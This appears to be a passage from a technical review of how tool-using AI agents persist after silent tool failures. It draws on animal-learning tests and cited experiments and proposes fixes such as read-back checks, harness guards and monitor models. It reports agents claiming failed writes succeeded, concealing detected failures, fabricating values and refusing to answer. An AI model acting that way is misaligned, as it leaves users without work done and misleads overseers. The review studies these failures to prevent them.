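They searched inefficiently, though. The seven names move in a single cycle, which allows a shortcut. If the old name for "read file" now runs "list users", the agent should next try the name that "list users" used to have, and so on until "read file" appears. That takes six extra calls for a tool that has moved. Each task needs four tools, so the chance that at least one has moved is

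1 − C(21,4)/C(28,4) ≈ 0.71,

and the expected cost is 0.71 × 6 ≈ 4.25 extra calls per task. Toh and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro used 5.6 times as many and Claude Sonnet 5 used 7.5 times as many. These ratios overstate the harm, because both models also made more calls than necessary when no names had moved. Compared with that condition, the moves added about 19 calls per task for Gemini and 21 for Claude, or between four and five times the cost of the shortcut.

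Gemini took the next step in the chain 11.0% of the time (10.8% by chance), and Claude did so 14.1% of the time (10.6% by chance). More reasoning reduced Claude's failed searches but didn't make it follow the chain more consistently. The shortcut depends on a fairly artificial pattern, so missing it is a minor failing. But it suggests that the agents recovered by searching broadly and made little use of the information in the unexpected result.

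Toh and colleagues also counted calls to tool names that no longer performed their original function. On average, one of the four tools a task needs has moved, so about one such call per task is hard to avoid. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.93 per task, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.33 and Qwen3.6-27B averaged 3.67.

In one of Qwen3.6-27B's runs, a tool that had searched for files began returning an empty list. The agent guessed that the file name might have a numeric suffix and kept calling the same tool with different patterns. Trying a new pattern is sensible after one empty search, but the agent could have seen from the first empty response that a different tool was answering, because each tool in this benchmark keeps its own output field names when it moves.

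## Judging whether persistence shows goal tracking or a learned routine

When Qwen3.6-27B kept trying new file patterns on a tool that no longer searched for files, it may have been repeating a routine, or it may have been trying to find the file while misunderstanding the tool. The calls look the same either way. Psychologists have a similar problem with a rat that keeps pressing a lever, and they use two tests to find out whether it presses for food or out of habit.

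### Two tests from animal learning

*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes goal-directed action as combining knowledge of what an action causes with the value of the outcome, and an experimenter can change either one.

A contingency degradation test changes what an action causes. In the standard version, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, an animal learns to press a lever for food and then gets the food whether or not it presses. A goal-directed animal then presses less, while an animal acting out of habit keeps pressing because it is responding to a situation in which pressing used to produce food.

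A devaluation test makes the food worthless without changing the lever. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, who trained animals to press a lever for food and then paired the food with a drug that causes nausea. Animals with brief training pressed less when they were returned to the lever. They got no food during this test, so they couldn't learn from the results of pressing and had to rely on what they already knew.

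*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar contrast between algorithms. An agent that plans with a model of its environment can adapt as soon as it learns that a route is blocked or a reward has changed, while one that has only stored a value for each action needs much more relearning.

### Contingency before and after a tool goes dead

The contingency between an action and an outcome is

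ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

Suppose that a working calendar tool stores 98% of the meetings an agent sends it, and that no meeting appears by itself. The table compares this with a tool that has gone dead, and with an office where an assistant adds every meeting that the agent leaves out:

| Situation | Meeting stored if the agent calls | Meeting stored if it doesn't | Contingency |
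|---|---|---|---|
| Working tool | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Dead tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant adds missing meetings | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

Contingency falls to zero in both of the last two rows, but the agent needs another way to store the meeting when the tool is dead, and needs to do nothing in the case with the assistant. Under devaluation, where the meeting no longer matters to anyone, the contingency is still 0.98 and the call is pointless only because nobody wants its result.

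Silent failures complicate the comparison with a lever because a rat can tell that no food has arrived, whereas the dead tool still returns "accepted: true" after every call. The contingency between calling and getting that message is 1 before and after the fault, so the agent has no reason to stop calling until it learns what is in the calendar.

### What people do with a dead button

People also keep using things that have stopped working, at least when there is no penalty for trying. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues, 2019), 27 patients and 27 healthy people pressed a key for small sums of money, and the link between pressing and reward varied across two-minute blocks. In the two blocks with no rewards, the healthy participants still pressed in 37% and 38% of the seconds.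 They pressed in only 26% and 29% of the seconds when rewards came 60% of the time whether or not they pressed. This may be because, when no rewards come, pressing is the only way to find out whether the key works again.

Vaghi and colleagues also asked participants how far pressing caused the rewards. The patients judged this about as accurately as the healthy group but pressed more when the contingency was low (0.3). They concluded that the patients were no longer acting on what they knew. But pressing carried no penalty, and at a contingency of 0.3 it still raised the chance of a reward, so pressing more was the better strategy. At zero contingency, where extra presses achieved nothing, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant (p = .08). A test of agents therefore needs to penalise wasted calls. It should also measure belief separately from behaviour, as this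 study did.

Long practice doesn't reliably produce habits in people either. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained participants for three days on two responses, giving one four times as much practice as the other. They then changed the task so that responding lowered the chance of a reward from 90% to 60%. In the first experiment, the rate of the more practised response fell from 90% to 38%, and the rate of the other fell from 88% to 36%. Two further experiments also found no effect of the extra practice.

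In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) built a simulated agent from a neural network with a simple policy and a more flexible one that is penalized for departing from it. The longer they trained the agent on a rewarded action, the more slowly it stopped once the action no longer earned the reward, because the simple policy had learned the action. An agent can therefore track reward and have a learned routine at the same time.

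### Four explanations for an agent that persists

The most charitable explanation is that the agent is pursuing its goal but believes the call worked. Nearly every "accepted" response it has seen was true, and checking the result each time uses up a call. On this explanation, an agent that moves on to the next meeting is acting sensibly on a false belief, and the tool is mostly to blame.

Alternatively, the agent may be copying a routine from its context. After five calls in the same form, a language model is likely to write a sixth in that form, whether or not the fifth one worked. Copying would also explain why agents repeat details that don't affect the goal, such as the time format that experienced agents carried over in Xu and colleagues' experiment. This explanation fits Gumaan's finding that copying accounted for most of the repetition in small models.

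Training may also have taught the agent to write reports that look complete. The people or models that rate an agent's answers often can't see the calendar, and may prefer "I've scheduled all five meetings" to "I'm not sure the last one was saved." Training on such ratings would reward the confident message whether or not the last meeting was saved, and would give the agent little reason to check for a failure. The agent could then report success even when it has information showing that the meeting is missing.

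Finally, the agent may retry because the fault could be temporary. If half of all retries get past a temporary fault, an agent that never retried would give up too easily. This explains repeated attempts at one missing write, but not why an agent would go on to the next meeting as if the write had succeeded.

These accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Lost effect shown | Shorter routine | Checking made cheap | Outcome no longer matters |
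|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Repairs the loss, switches tools | Slightly more checking | Checks more | Stops calling |
| Copied routine | Carries on | Persists less | No change, unless the routine includes checks | Carries on |
| Complete-looking report | Still claims success if the reader can't see the loss | No change | No change | Stops only if nobody expects a report on it |
| Retry | Repeats the missing write, then switches | No change | Checks between retries | Stops retrying |

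Shortening the routine is a less clean test than it appears, because a run of successes is also evidence that the tool works. Suppose that an agent starts with no idea how reliable a tool is, treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* successes and no failures, the probability that the next call fails is

1 / (*n* + 2),

which is 33% after one success and 8% after ten. A read-back is worth making if this probability times the cost of a lost meeting exceeds the cost of the check. If a lost meeting costs as much as six calls and a check costs one, the expected loss is 2 calls after one success and 0.5 after ten. An agent that cared only about its goal would check in the first case and not in the second. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by replacing the ten calls with a note saying that the tool has worked ten times out of ten. The note supplies the evidence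 without supplying a pattern to copy.

In a devaluation test, the agent should have to infer that the other meetings no longer matter, for example from an email saying that the project has ended. If the user says "don't bother with the other meetings", an agent that stops has followed an instruction, which even a rigid agent might do.

### Why the agent has to see the loss

Before the agent sees that the meeting is missing, it could carry on under any of the accounts, so we can't use that behavior to choose between them. Suppose goal tracking and copying seem equally likely at first, and an agent would carry on after a false "accepted" with probability 0.95 under either. If it carries on, the odds are still 1 to 1. Now suppose the agent has seen the calendar without the meeting, and a goal-tracking agent would then carry on with probability 0.1 and a copying agent with probability 0.9. If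 it carries on, copying becomes nine times as likely as goal tracking.

By this reasoning, most failures in experiments on lost writes are not evidence of how committed the agents were to their goal. For example, most of Xu and colleagues' agents that failed had never read back the result. Skipping this check matters a great deal to users, but an agent may skip it because it expects the write to have worked.

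An agent may not have noticed evidence that is in its context. Vaghi and colleagues could ask their participants at the end of each block what they believed. With an agent, the experimenter can ask without disturbing the original run, by copying it just after the calendar appears and asking the copy whether the meeting is there. Asking in the original run might prompt the agent to look again. If the copy answers correctly and the original still carries on, a mistaken belief probably doesn't explain the persistence.

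### Weighing the evidence

The best evidence for mistaken belief is that agents usually correct themselves after they check. Xu and colleagues' agents nearly always corrected a failed write once they had read it back, although a single model accounted for more than half of those cases. In He and colleagues' airline experiment, agents also usually dropped a false claim when they later saw the unchanged reservation. Evidence that agents hadn't asked for also made some difference. Xu and colleagues' agents used the outdated form in 69% of runs when the tool definition showed the change, compared with 99% when only the documentation did.

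The evidence against goal tracking comes from a version of the service that returned the stored record after every write. In 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the agent received a record showing the wrong state and didn't write again, even though it had a working way to fix the problem. The 79% success rate implies about 370 runs in all, so this happened in roughly one run in six.

The two results probably differ because an agent that chooses to read back its own write is already checking for a mismatch, while a record that arrives with every response is easy to overlook. Nobody asked copies of the agents in the 59 runs what the record said, so some of those agents may not have noticed the mismatch. The 59 runs count against the simplest version of mistaken belief, in which agents act on whatever evidence is in front of them, but they don't show that the agents were indifferent to the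 goal.

The more experience agents had, the less often they succeeded after a change, which fits copying. It also fits an agent that becomes more confident and stops checking, as in the calculation above. Confidence in the tool doesn't explain the copied time formats as easily, although keeping a format that works is harmless. Xu and colleagues say they haven't established why experienced agents stop checking. They compare it with the Einstellung effect, in which people keep using a familiar method when a simpler one is available, but claim only that the behaviour is similar.

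Agents also copy checks from examples, reading back their writes far more often when the example includes a check. A read-back can therefore be part of a learned routine, and an experimenter who counts it as a sign of goal tracking may be measuring the example's influence. The agent's response to a missing meeting is more informative than whether it checked for one.

The account based on training has the least direct support. Xu and colleagues' agents nearly always reported their failed writes as successes, but an agent that mistook the failed call for a success would report the same thing. Agents concealing failures they had detected would be better evidence. In Zhu and colleagues' test with visible failures, three models concealed the failure far more often when the user demanded a choice than when the prompt was neutral. None of these experiments varied how the models were trained, so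 the claim that training causes the false reports is untested.

### Goal-directedness in language-model agents

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how far a model uses the abilities it has. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

One of their tasks is to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block any number of times, with random errors of about 10%. They also test how well it can measure by asking it only to estimate one block's height. Suppose that choosing blocks at random gives an average tower of 15 cm, careful measuring would give 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3.

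Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, and all of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then started building. This resembles an agent that can read back a write but doesn't. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been balancing the task against a trained preference for finishing quickly.

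Everitt and colleagues treat persistence as evidence of goal-directedness, while habit researchers treat it as evidence against. In one test, a tower collapses while the model is building it, and the model can rebuild or give up. Models that scored higher on the main measure of goal-directedness tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. Persistence after a setback suggests goal-directedness if trying again could help, but counts against it if the agent has seen that trying again can't help. Everitt and colleagues also used the number of measurements as a sign of persistence, but they warn that models sometimes get stuck in loops, so this measure can't separate habitual from deliberate behaviour.

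They also told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, and its performance fell. This crude form of devaluation shows that the model responds to what a prompt says about the task's value, but not that it would stop a particular action once that action's result became worthless.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing contingency. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through a grid towards a goal square. In one version, it needed a key to get past a locked door, and it collected the key in every run. In another version, there was no door, so the key made no difference to reaching the goal, but the agent still collected it in 17% of runs. In this version, 75% of the agent's suboptimal moves were towards the key.

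The fall from 100% to 17% shows that the agent mostly responded to whether the key was useful. It could see the whole grid, though, so it didn't have to discover that an action had stopped working. Its remaining tendency to go for the key probably came from training or from the prompt, which explained what keys do.

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide to goals, since an agent may fail for lack of ability or do the right thing for the wrong reason. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and some of the agent's planned moves. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with what the probes recovered. A similar probe might show whether an agent that reports a meeting as scheduled internally represents it as missing, which would help distinguish a false belief from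 a false report.

Persistence can also be harmless. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose repeatedly between two options that gave rewards equally often. At one setting, DeepSeek chose each option half the time on average, but the standard deviation was 0.45 out of a possible 0.5, so in most sessions it must have chosen the same option almost every time. The standard deviation for people was 0.18. Total rewards were near chance, so sticking with one option was no worse than switching. The runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro stuck to one group of tools are better evidence of rigidity, because those tools had stopped working.

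Models may also misjudge whether an action affects an outcome, even when they have all the data. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models lists of patients who recovered equally often with and without a treatment. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct answer was 0. GPT-4o-Mini averaged 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. These are old models, and they may avoid the ends of a scale. A tool that silently does nothing should be easier to judge, since the outcome never occurs.

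### Contingency tests on language models

A training experiment provides one fairly clear test of contingency in a language model. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) started with a small model that had learned to answer "B, then A" in a two-turn game, then trained pairs of identical copies further. One copy was rewarded with probability 0.9 for that answer and 0.1 for any other, a contingency of 0.8. Its partner received the same rewards at the same moments, whatever it answered. Both copies received a small penalty for starting with B.

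Across eight pairs, the copies whose answers earned the rewards gave "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while their partners gave it in 634. The partners mostly moved to "A, then A", which avoided the penalty. So they largely gave up an answer that no longer earned rewards, even though rewards kept arriving. This happened over 64 rounds of weight updates. An agent that discovers mid-task that a tool does nothing has to adapt from its context alone, which may be quite different.

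Schulz and Scheuber proposed a devaluation test in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (November 2026) but haven't run it. They would train two copies of an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, one briefly and the other at length. They would then make an outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback.

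Schulz and Scheuber aim to separate two explanations of compulsive behaviour. If the agent has weak knowledge of which response leads to which outcome, it should keep responding after both short and long training. If its habits are too strong, it should do so only after long training, while retaining its knowledge of what each response leads to. They also propose silencing the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response, which should restore sensitivity only if habit is the cause. They acknowledge that current networks rarely have parts that separate so neatly.

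Their main worry is that a language model has read about habits and may act out the expected pattern. They suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result beforehand, and not counting the result as evidence for an explanation if those models predicted it. The distinction between having a habit and imitating one matters for claims about human psychology, but less to someone whose meetings are missing, because an agent that carries on after seeing the loss is a problem either way.

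Nobody seems to have published a full contingency test of a tool-using agent, though one could easily have gone unnoticed. A full test would vary how likely the outcome is both when the agent makes the call and when it doesn't, let the agent see the result, and measure its beliefs separately from its calls. Existing studies do some of this. The lost-write experiments remove the effect of a call, but they usually hide the loss from the agent and don't include a condition in which the outcome happens without the call.

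### A worked design

Suppose that an agent has to schedule ten meetings, which the user requests one at a time. The tool that creates events works for the first five. An import tool works throughout, and a limit of 20 calls gives wasted calls a cost. There are five conditions:

- **Hidden:** from the sixth meeting onwards, the tool stores nothing but still returns "accepted: true". The agent can list the calendar if it chooses.
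- **Shown:** the same fault, but each new request comes with the current list of meetings.
- **Short routine:** as in the shown condition, but the tool goes dead after one meeting.
- **Already there:** the tool works, but from the seventh request onwards an assistant has already added each meeting, and the list shows it.
- **Cancelled:** the tool works, but an email arrives with the seventh request saying that the project has ended. The user keeps sending the requests.

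Vaghi and colleagues' ratio gives a simple score. If *b* is the number of calls to the event-creating tool per request before the change and *a* the number afterwards, the score is

*b* / (*b* + *a*).

The score is 0.5 if the agent carries on as before and 1 if it stops. Counting starts with the first request after the agent could have seen the change, usually the seventh. In the shown condition, an agent that retries the missing meeting once and then imports the rest makes one call over four requests, so *a* = 0.25 and its score is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. An agent that retries three times before switching has *a* = 0.75 and scores 0.57. In the short-routine condition, the agent can see the loss earlier, so counting starts at the third request. The same retries are then spread over eight requests instead of four, and the scores rise to 0.89 and 0.73.

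With some guesses about how many retries each kind of agent makes, the predictions are these:

| Account | Hidden | Shown | Short routine | Already there | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied routine | 0.5 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Complete-looking report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Retry | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |

By the argument above, the hidden condition doesn't separate the accounts, but it is still useful for studying when agents check their work. The experimenter can run it once with calendar listings that use no calls and once with listings that use three calls each. An agent that weighs the risk of a lost meeting should list the calendar more often when listing uses no calls, while one that copies a routine without checks should rarely list it in either version.

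In the shown condition, scores of 0.5 and 0.57 are too close to distinguish copying from retrying, but the experimenter can tell them apart from the log. An agent that retries keeps sending the sixth meeting, while one that copies a routine sends the seventh, eighth and ninth. To distinguish copying from a trained tendency to produce good reports, the experimenter can tell the agent that the user sees the same list. We would expect this to make the agent repair the calendar or admit the failure only if it has that tendency.

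The cancelled condition needs the most careful interpretation, because an agent might keep scheduling meetings out of obedience to a request that the user never withdrew. Asking a copy of the run whether anyone still needs the meetings would show whether the agent understood the email, but not whether it kept scheduling out of obedience or habit. The already-there condition avoids this problem because the user has no reason to want the same meeting twice.

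An average score of 0.65 in the shown condition might come from an agent that hesitates in every run, or from one that switches promptly in half its runs and never switches in the rest. The experimenter should check how scores vary across runs before deciding that an agent is partly goal-directed.

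## Getting agents to catch calls that did nothing

A user whose meeting was never scheduled needs the problem fixed, whether the agent mistakenly believed it had scheduled the meeting or was copying a routine. Developers can change the agent's instructions, the tools, the harness or the model's training. Instructions are the easiest to change, but their effects are the hardest to predict.

### Why some instructions work

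When Kraishan told two Claude models to check each result, they still noticed only about 60% of corrupted values. Other instructions did much better, and one did harm:

| Instruction | Fault | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read back each write and correct it (Xu and colleagues) | Outdated write accepted | 46% success | 91% success |
| Read the documentation before writing, in the system prompt (same study) | Outdated write accepted | 46% success | 29% success |
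| The same, next to the user's request | Outdated write accepted | 45% success | 99% success |
| Check that results make sense, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Zhu and colleagues) | Absurd value on the first call | 6.75% success | 43.25% success |
| The same, MiniMax-M2.7 | Absurd value on the first call | 9.5% success | 9.25% success |
| Never invent a value (Kaynar and colleagues) | Partial data | 38% fabricated | 40% fabricated |
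| Don't trust results blindly (Dip and colleagues) | Plausible wrong count | 74.0% wrong | 73.3% wrong |

The first three rows concern writes and the rest concern corrupted data.

The last two instructions failed because the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. When it adds up half a revenue table, for example, nothing indicates that the total is made up. The same honesty clause helped when the tool returned an error. After a denied permission, it cut fabrication from 15% to 6%. Across all faults, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and the number of correct answers hardly changed.

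ToolMaze's faults are easier to spot, since a negative price is suspicious on its own. Even so, the warning's effect varied greatly between models. On the same faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 5.75% to 27.75%, and GLM-5.1 from 8% to 14.75%. The warning also included a note that other combinations of tools might work and permission to stop, so the request to check results may not account for all of the improvement.

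An instruction to read back what was written suits writes that have no effect, because the response contains nothing to inspect and the agent has to get evidence separately. This instruction worked from the system prompt, but the instruction to read the documentation did not. Xu and colleagues found that agents followed the documentation instruction in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones. The agents probably skipped it because they thought they already knew the answer. An agent can't know from an earlier task whether the calendar has stored a new meeting, so it has less reason to skip the read-back.

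When the researchers put the documentation instruction next to the final request, every agent searched. But the instruction helps only if the documentation contains the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent still searched, but success was 25%, compared with 23% without the instruction. Reading back still raised success to 69%, although Muse-Glimmer-30B reached only 21%. With complete documentation, announcing only that the service had changed raised success from 46% to 50%.

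The read-back instruction raised the number of model calls per task from 4.0 to 6.5 with complete documentation, and from 4.8 to 10.6 with incomplete documentation.

A policy for switching tools can also help when the agent can see that a tool has failed. Ye told agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's set-shifting accuracy, the product of its shares of calls to the reliable group, rose from .14 to .86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from .38 to .74. MiMo-v2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved less, from .13 to .15 and from .25 to .32. GPT-5.5 had already completed most requests, so much of its gain came from dropping unnecessary calls. DeepSeek's gain mattered more to users, because without the policy it had omitted the reliable group in 36% of turns after a move to a new group, and with the policy it no longer did. These tools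 returned failure messages, and the policy would not prompt an agent to switch after a failed call that it thought had succeeded.

Agents may also need permission to leave a question unanswered. Dip and colleagues warned agents when a count had failed a consistency check, but the agents still gave a wrong count in 70.1% of faulted runs. When the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count couldn't be determined, this fell to an average of 18.2%, ranging from 0% to 59% across seven models. Naming other tools in the warning also reduced wrong answers, to 37.2%, which fits Panthi and Abdelfattah's finding that a warning works better with a list of alternatives.

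Asking the model to run the consistency check itself worked less well. Three GPT-5.6 models then gave wrong counts in only 4.5% of faulted runs, but their accuracy with working tools fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

### Tools that reveal the failure

A tool can return the stored record with every write, so that the agent doesn't have to ask for it. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, when a change had made the agent's experience outdated, this raised success from 45% to 79% and model calls per task from 4.0 to 4.6. When the experience was still valid, calls fell from 2.9 to 2.7, probably because fewer agents read the record back separately.

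The record helped some models more than others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 33% to 98%, but MiniMax-M3 only from 7% to 43%. In most of the remaining failures (59 runs), the agent received a wrong record and didn't write again. A tool might therefore do better to compare the record with the request and return an explicit error if they differ, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

The record must come from a fresh read of the database. If the service copies the agent's request into its response, a meeting that it failed to store will still appear in that response with all its participants.

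Tools can also reject calls that contain unrecognized parameters. This turns a silent failure into an explicit error, which agents handle much better. Dip and colleagues tested this on read calls by giving agents documentation for nine public APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a check, the agents gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs and a correct one in 3.5%. When the harness rejected any parameter missing from the API's published list, wrong answers fell to 21.0% and correct ones rose to 70.8%. The rejection listed the allowed parameters, so the agent could often fix its query.

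Such a check examines only parameter names. On the four APIs that expect filters inside a longer query string, agents with the full set of checks still gave wrong counts in 29 to 57% of runs. The check also can't catch a bad value for a valid parameter. When the documentation gave the wrong date format for iNaturalist, a wildlife database, every answer was wrong. A different check, which changes a filter's value and tests whether the count changes, reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but correct answers reached only 2.9% because the agents mostly gave no count.

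### Checking the intended effect

A harness can check writes itself instead of relying on the agent to remember. Mansoor and colleagues describe the main parts of such a check. For the meeting with Grace and Erin, it could work like this:

1. Before the call, the harness states the intended effect as a condition on the stored data. Here the condition is that the event exists **and** starts at 1:00 p.m. **and** lasts 60 minutes **and** includes Grace and Erin. Checking only that the event exists would miss the missing participants.
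2. The harness sends the call with an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeat of the same request and avoid acting on it twice.
3. It reads the event back with a call that can't change anything.
4. It compares the record with the condition and reaches one of three verdicts: true, false or unknown.
5. If the verdict is true, it reports success to the agent. If it is unknown, the harness waits and reads again. If it is false, the harness resends the write or returns an explicit error to the agent.
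6. If the verdict is still unknown after a fixed number of reads, the harness reports the write as unconfirmed.

The "unknown" verdict is needed because an update may exist but not yet be visible. Suppose that the service loses a fraction *f* of writes, and that a successful write is still invisible at the time of the read with probability *u*. If the event is missing, the probability that the service lost it is

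*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*u*).

If the service loses 1% of writes and 10% of successful ones are still invisible when the harness checks, a missing write has only a 9% probability of being lost. Resending it would usually risk a duplicate. If the harness waits until only 0.01% of successful writes are still invisible, the probability rises to 99%, and treating the write as lost makes sense. The developer therefore needs some measurement of how long updates take to appear.

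As published, Mansoor and colleagues' procedure runs the check only when the response is ambiguous, as after a timeout. If the service returns success, the procedure ends, so it would accept the meeting with no participants. Skipping the check is reasonable for their main aim of preventing duplicate actions when a response gets lost. They tested the procedure with a Gemini Flash-Lite model on two simulated tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, and report significantly fewer duplicates with a similar rate of task success. To catch writes that have no effect, the harness also has to run the check after a success response.

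If the service has recorded the idempotency key as handled but lost the write, it may answer the retry with the old success message. A new key would avoid this but would also remove the protection against duplicates, so the harness should change the key only once it is confident that the first write isn't just slow to appear.

The main drawback is that someone has to write a condition for each kind of action, because the harness can't derive from a call alone that an active customer should also have an activation date. Someone also has to decide which differences matter, since a service may legitimately store a time in another format.

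### Withholding results that fail a check

Reads need a different check because there is no intended change to look for. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, which adds extra queries to a harness and can prevent the agent from using a result. For a count with several filters, it tests the counting identity from the tissue-sample example on every filter. If the test fails, SilentGuard resends the original query once, and if the new result also fails, it removes the count from the response. It then accepts only an answer based on a query that passed, and after rejecting two answers it reports that the count can't be determined.

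SilentGuard is more lenient when a result breaks a rule learned from past responses, such as "prices are positive", because these rules can raise false alarms. If a rule has held in *n* clean responses, SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2). It withholds the result only if this rate is at most 1%, which takes at least 98 clean responses, and otherwise gives a warning. None of the learned rules in the experiments had that many, so they only produced warnings.

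On the faults it was designed for, SilentGuard reduced wrong counts from 74.0% to 1.7% across seven open-weight models, and from 70.2% to 0.5% across three GPT-5.6 models. Accuracy with working tools stayed at 84.9% for the open-weight models. Removing the failed count was important, because when the harness rejected bad answers but left that count visible, the GPT-5.6 models still gave wrong answers in 33.9% of runs. In the open-weight models' logs, agents often kept changing the query until some other count passed the check, which is a likely reason for these errors.

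SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. The share of correct counts under a fault also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm of a wrong answer. SilentGuard gives up 14.0 points of correct answers to avoid 72.3 points of wrong ones, so it is worth using if a wrong answer does more than

14.0 / 72.3 ≈ 0.19

times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Most people who need an accurate count would accept that.

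The protection is weaker against faults that keep the sums consistent. On six new fault types, which Dip and colleagues tested without a model, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. All the remaining errors came from faults the check couldn't detect. A version that repaired the count by another route gave more correct answers, but it also labelled 49 wrong counts as verified, which would give readers less reason to question them than if the harness had done nothing.

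SilentGuard makes no model calls of its own, but the agent takes more turns. A faulted run took 18.9 seconds and 9,055 tokens with SilentGuard, compared with 9.2 seconds and 3,183 tokens without it. Stopping at the first failed check would catch the same faults with 2.3 extra queries per faulted result instead of 5.2.

Sending every call twice is simpler than SilentGuard and works better for short faults. When only the first call to a tool returned a wrong value, sending calls twice raised task success in ToolMaze from 39.9% to 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. It barely helped with persistent faults. It also repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run, so a harness should use it only for calls that read data.

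### Commands that wait for an answer

For command-line programs, the harness can often detect the problem before the program skips its action. Yang and colleagues built Receipt, which keeps a command's input open and checks with the operating system ten times a second whether any part of the program is blocked reading that input. If this lasts for one second with no output and almost no processor use, Receipt reports to the agent that the command is waiting, but doesn't answer the program's question itself.

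In the TRIPWIRE tasks, agents made 9 false claims of success with Receipt, compared with 28 at a plain terminal and 34 with closed input. Receipt also used 24.4% fewer tokens than the plain terminal, because the agent didn't have to guess why a command had stalled. It detected 85.0% of the tested waits with no false alarms, and in a commercial system its checks took a median of at most 0.54 milliseconds per shell call.

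Yang and colleagues also tried to predict from a command's text whether it would wait. On unfamiliar programs, their best predictor had an average precision of only 0.477 for waits with an open pipe and 0.395 for waits at a terminal. Adding an option such as "--yes" to commands known to wait is still sensible, but it will miss other commands, and it may approve a deletion the user would have wanted to reconsider.

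Receipt covers programs that wait for input. It wouldn't detect a program that accepts a valid command, doesn't prompt for input and does nothing. Detecting that still requires checking the files or records the command was meant to change.

### A second model as a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to monitor the agents' runs. After the first visible error, it reviewed every step and could suggest a correction, such as ending a retry loop. Before the final answer, the monitor used code to check whether the stated values appeared in the tool results and whether totals could be recomputed from the rows. After these checks, Sonnet judged whether the agent had answered the right question. The agent could revise its answer once after an objection.

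The monitor uses code for its main checks because an earlier approach failed. When the monitor's model had to judge whether an answer was fabricated, 39 of its 118 objections were to correct answers and 46 were to wrong ones.

The final version raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. However, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points, even as its fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points. Supervision added an average of 6.4 calls per run to a model stronger than any of the agents, while the agents took about 11 steps per run.

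The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, because a truncated result contains no error to trigger a review. The code checks don't help much either, since a total computed from truncated data matches the rows the agent received. Fabrication on these tasks fell from 38.3% to 32.1% with the full monitor, but did not fall when the final model check was removed.

### Keeping a useful record of failures

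Once a failure is visible, the harness can reduce pointless repetition by changing how it records the failure. Gumaan's results suggest that describing the failure without including the failed call, as in "the calendar rejected the participants field", may work better than keeping the full call or recording nothing.

In Chen and colleagues' *DeLoop* experiments, the one-line notes addressed loops that occurred while tools were working. If a call to create an event silently failed, a note reading "event created" would preserve the agent's false belief that the call had worked.

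### Training

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trains models on examples in which an agent recovers from tool failures such as timeouts, exceptions and inconsistent outputs. This should help an agent choose what to do once it has detected a problem, but if a write does nothing and still returns a normal success message, the training doesn't give the agent evidence that the write did nothing.

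A trained model may still depend on outside evidence. Dip and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4-mini, a small model, to give no count when the harness warned that a check had failed. They trained it on only one fault, an ignored final filter. Wrong answers on that fault fell from 100% to zero, and on five other faults from 73.3% to 6.7%. But the model still could not detect faults without the warning. When an API gave false answers that passed the check, the model was wrong every time.

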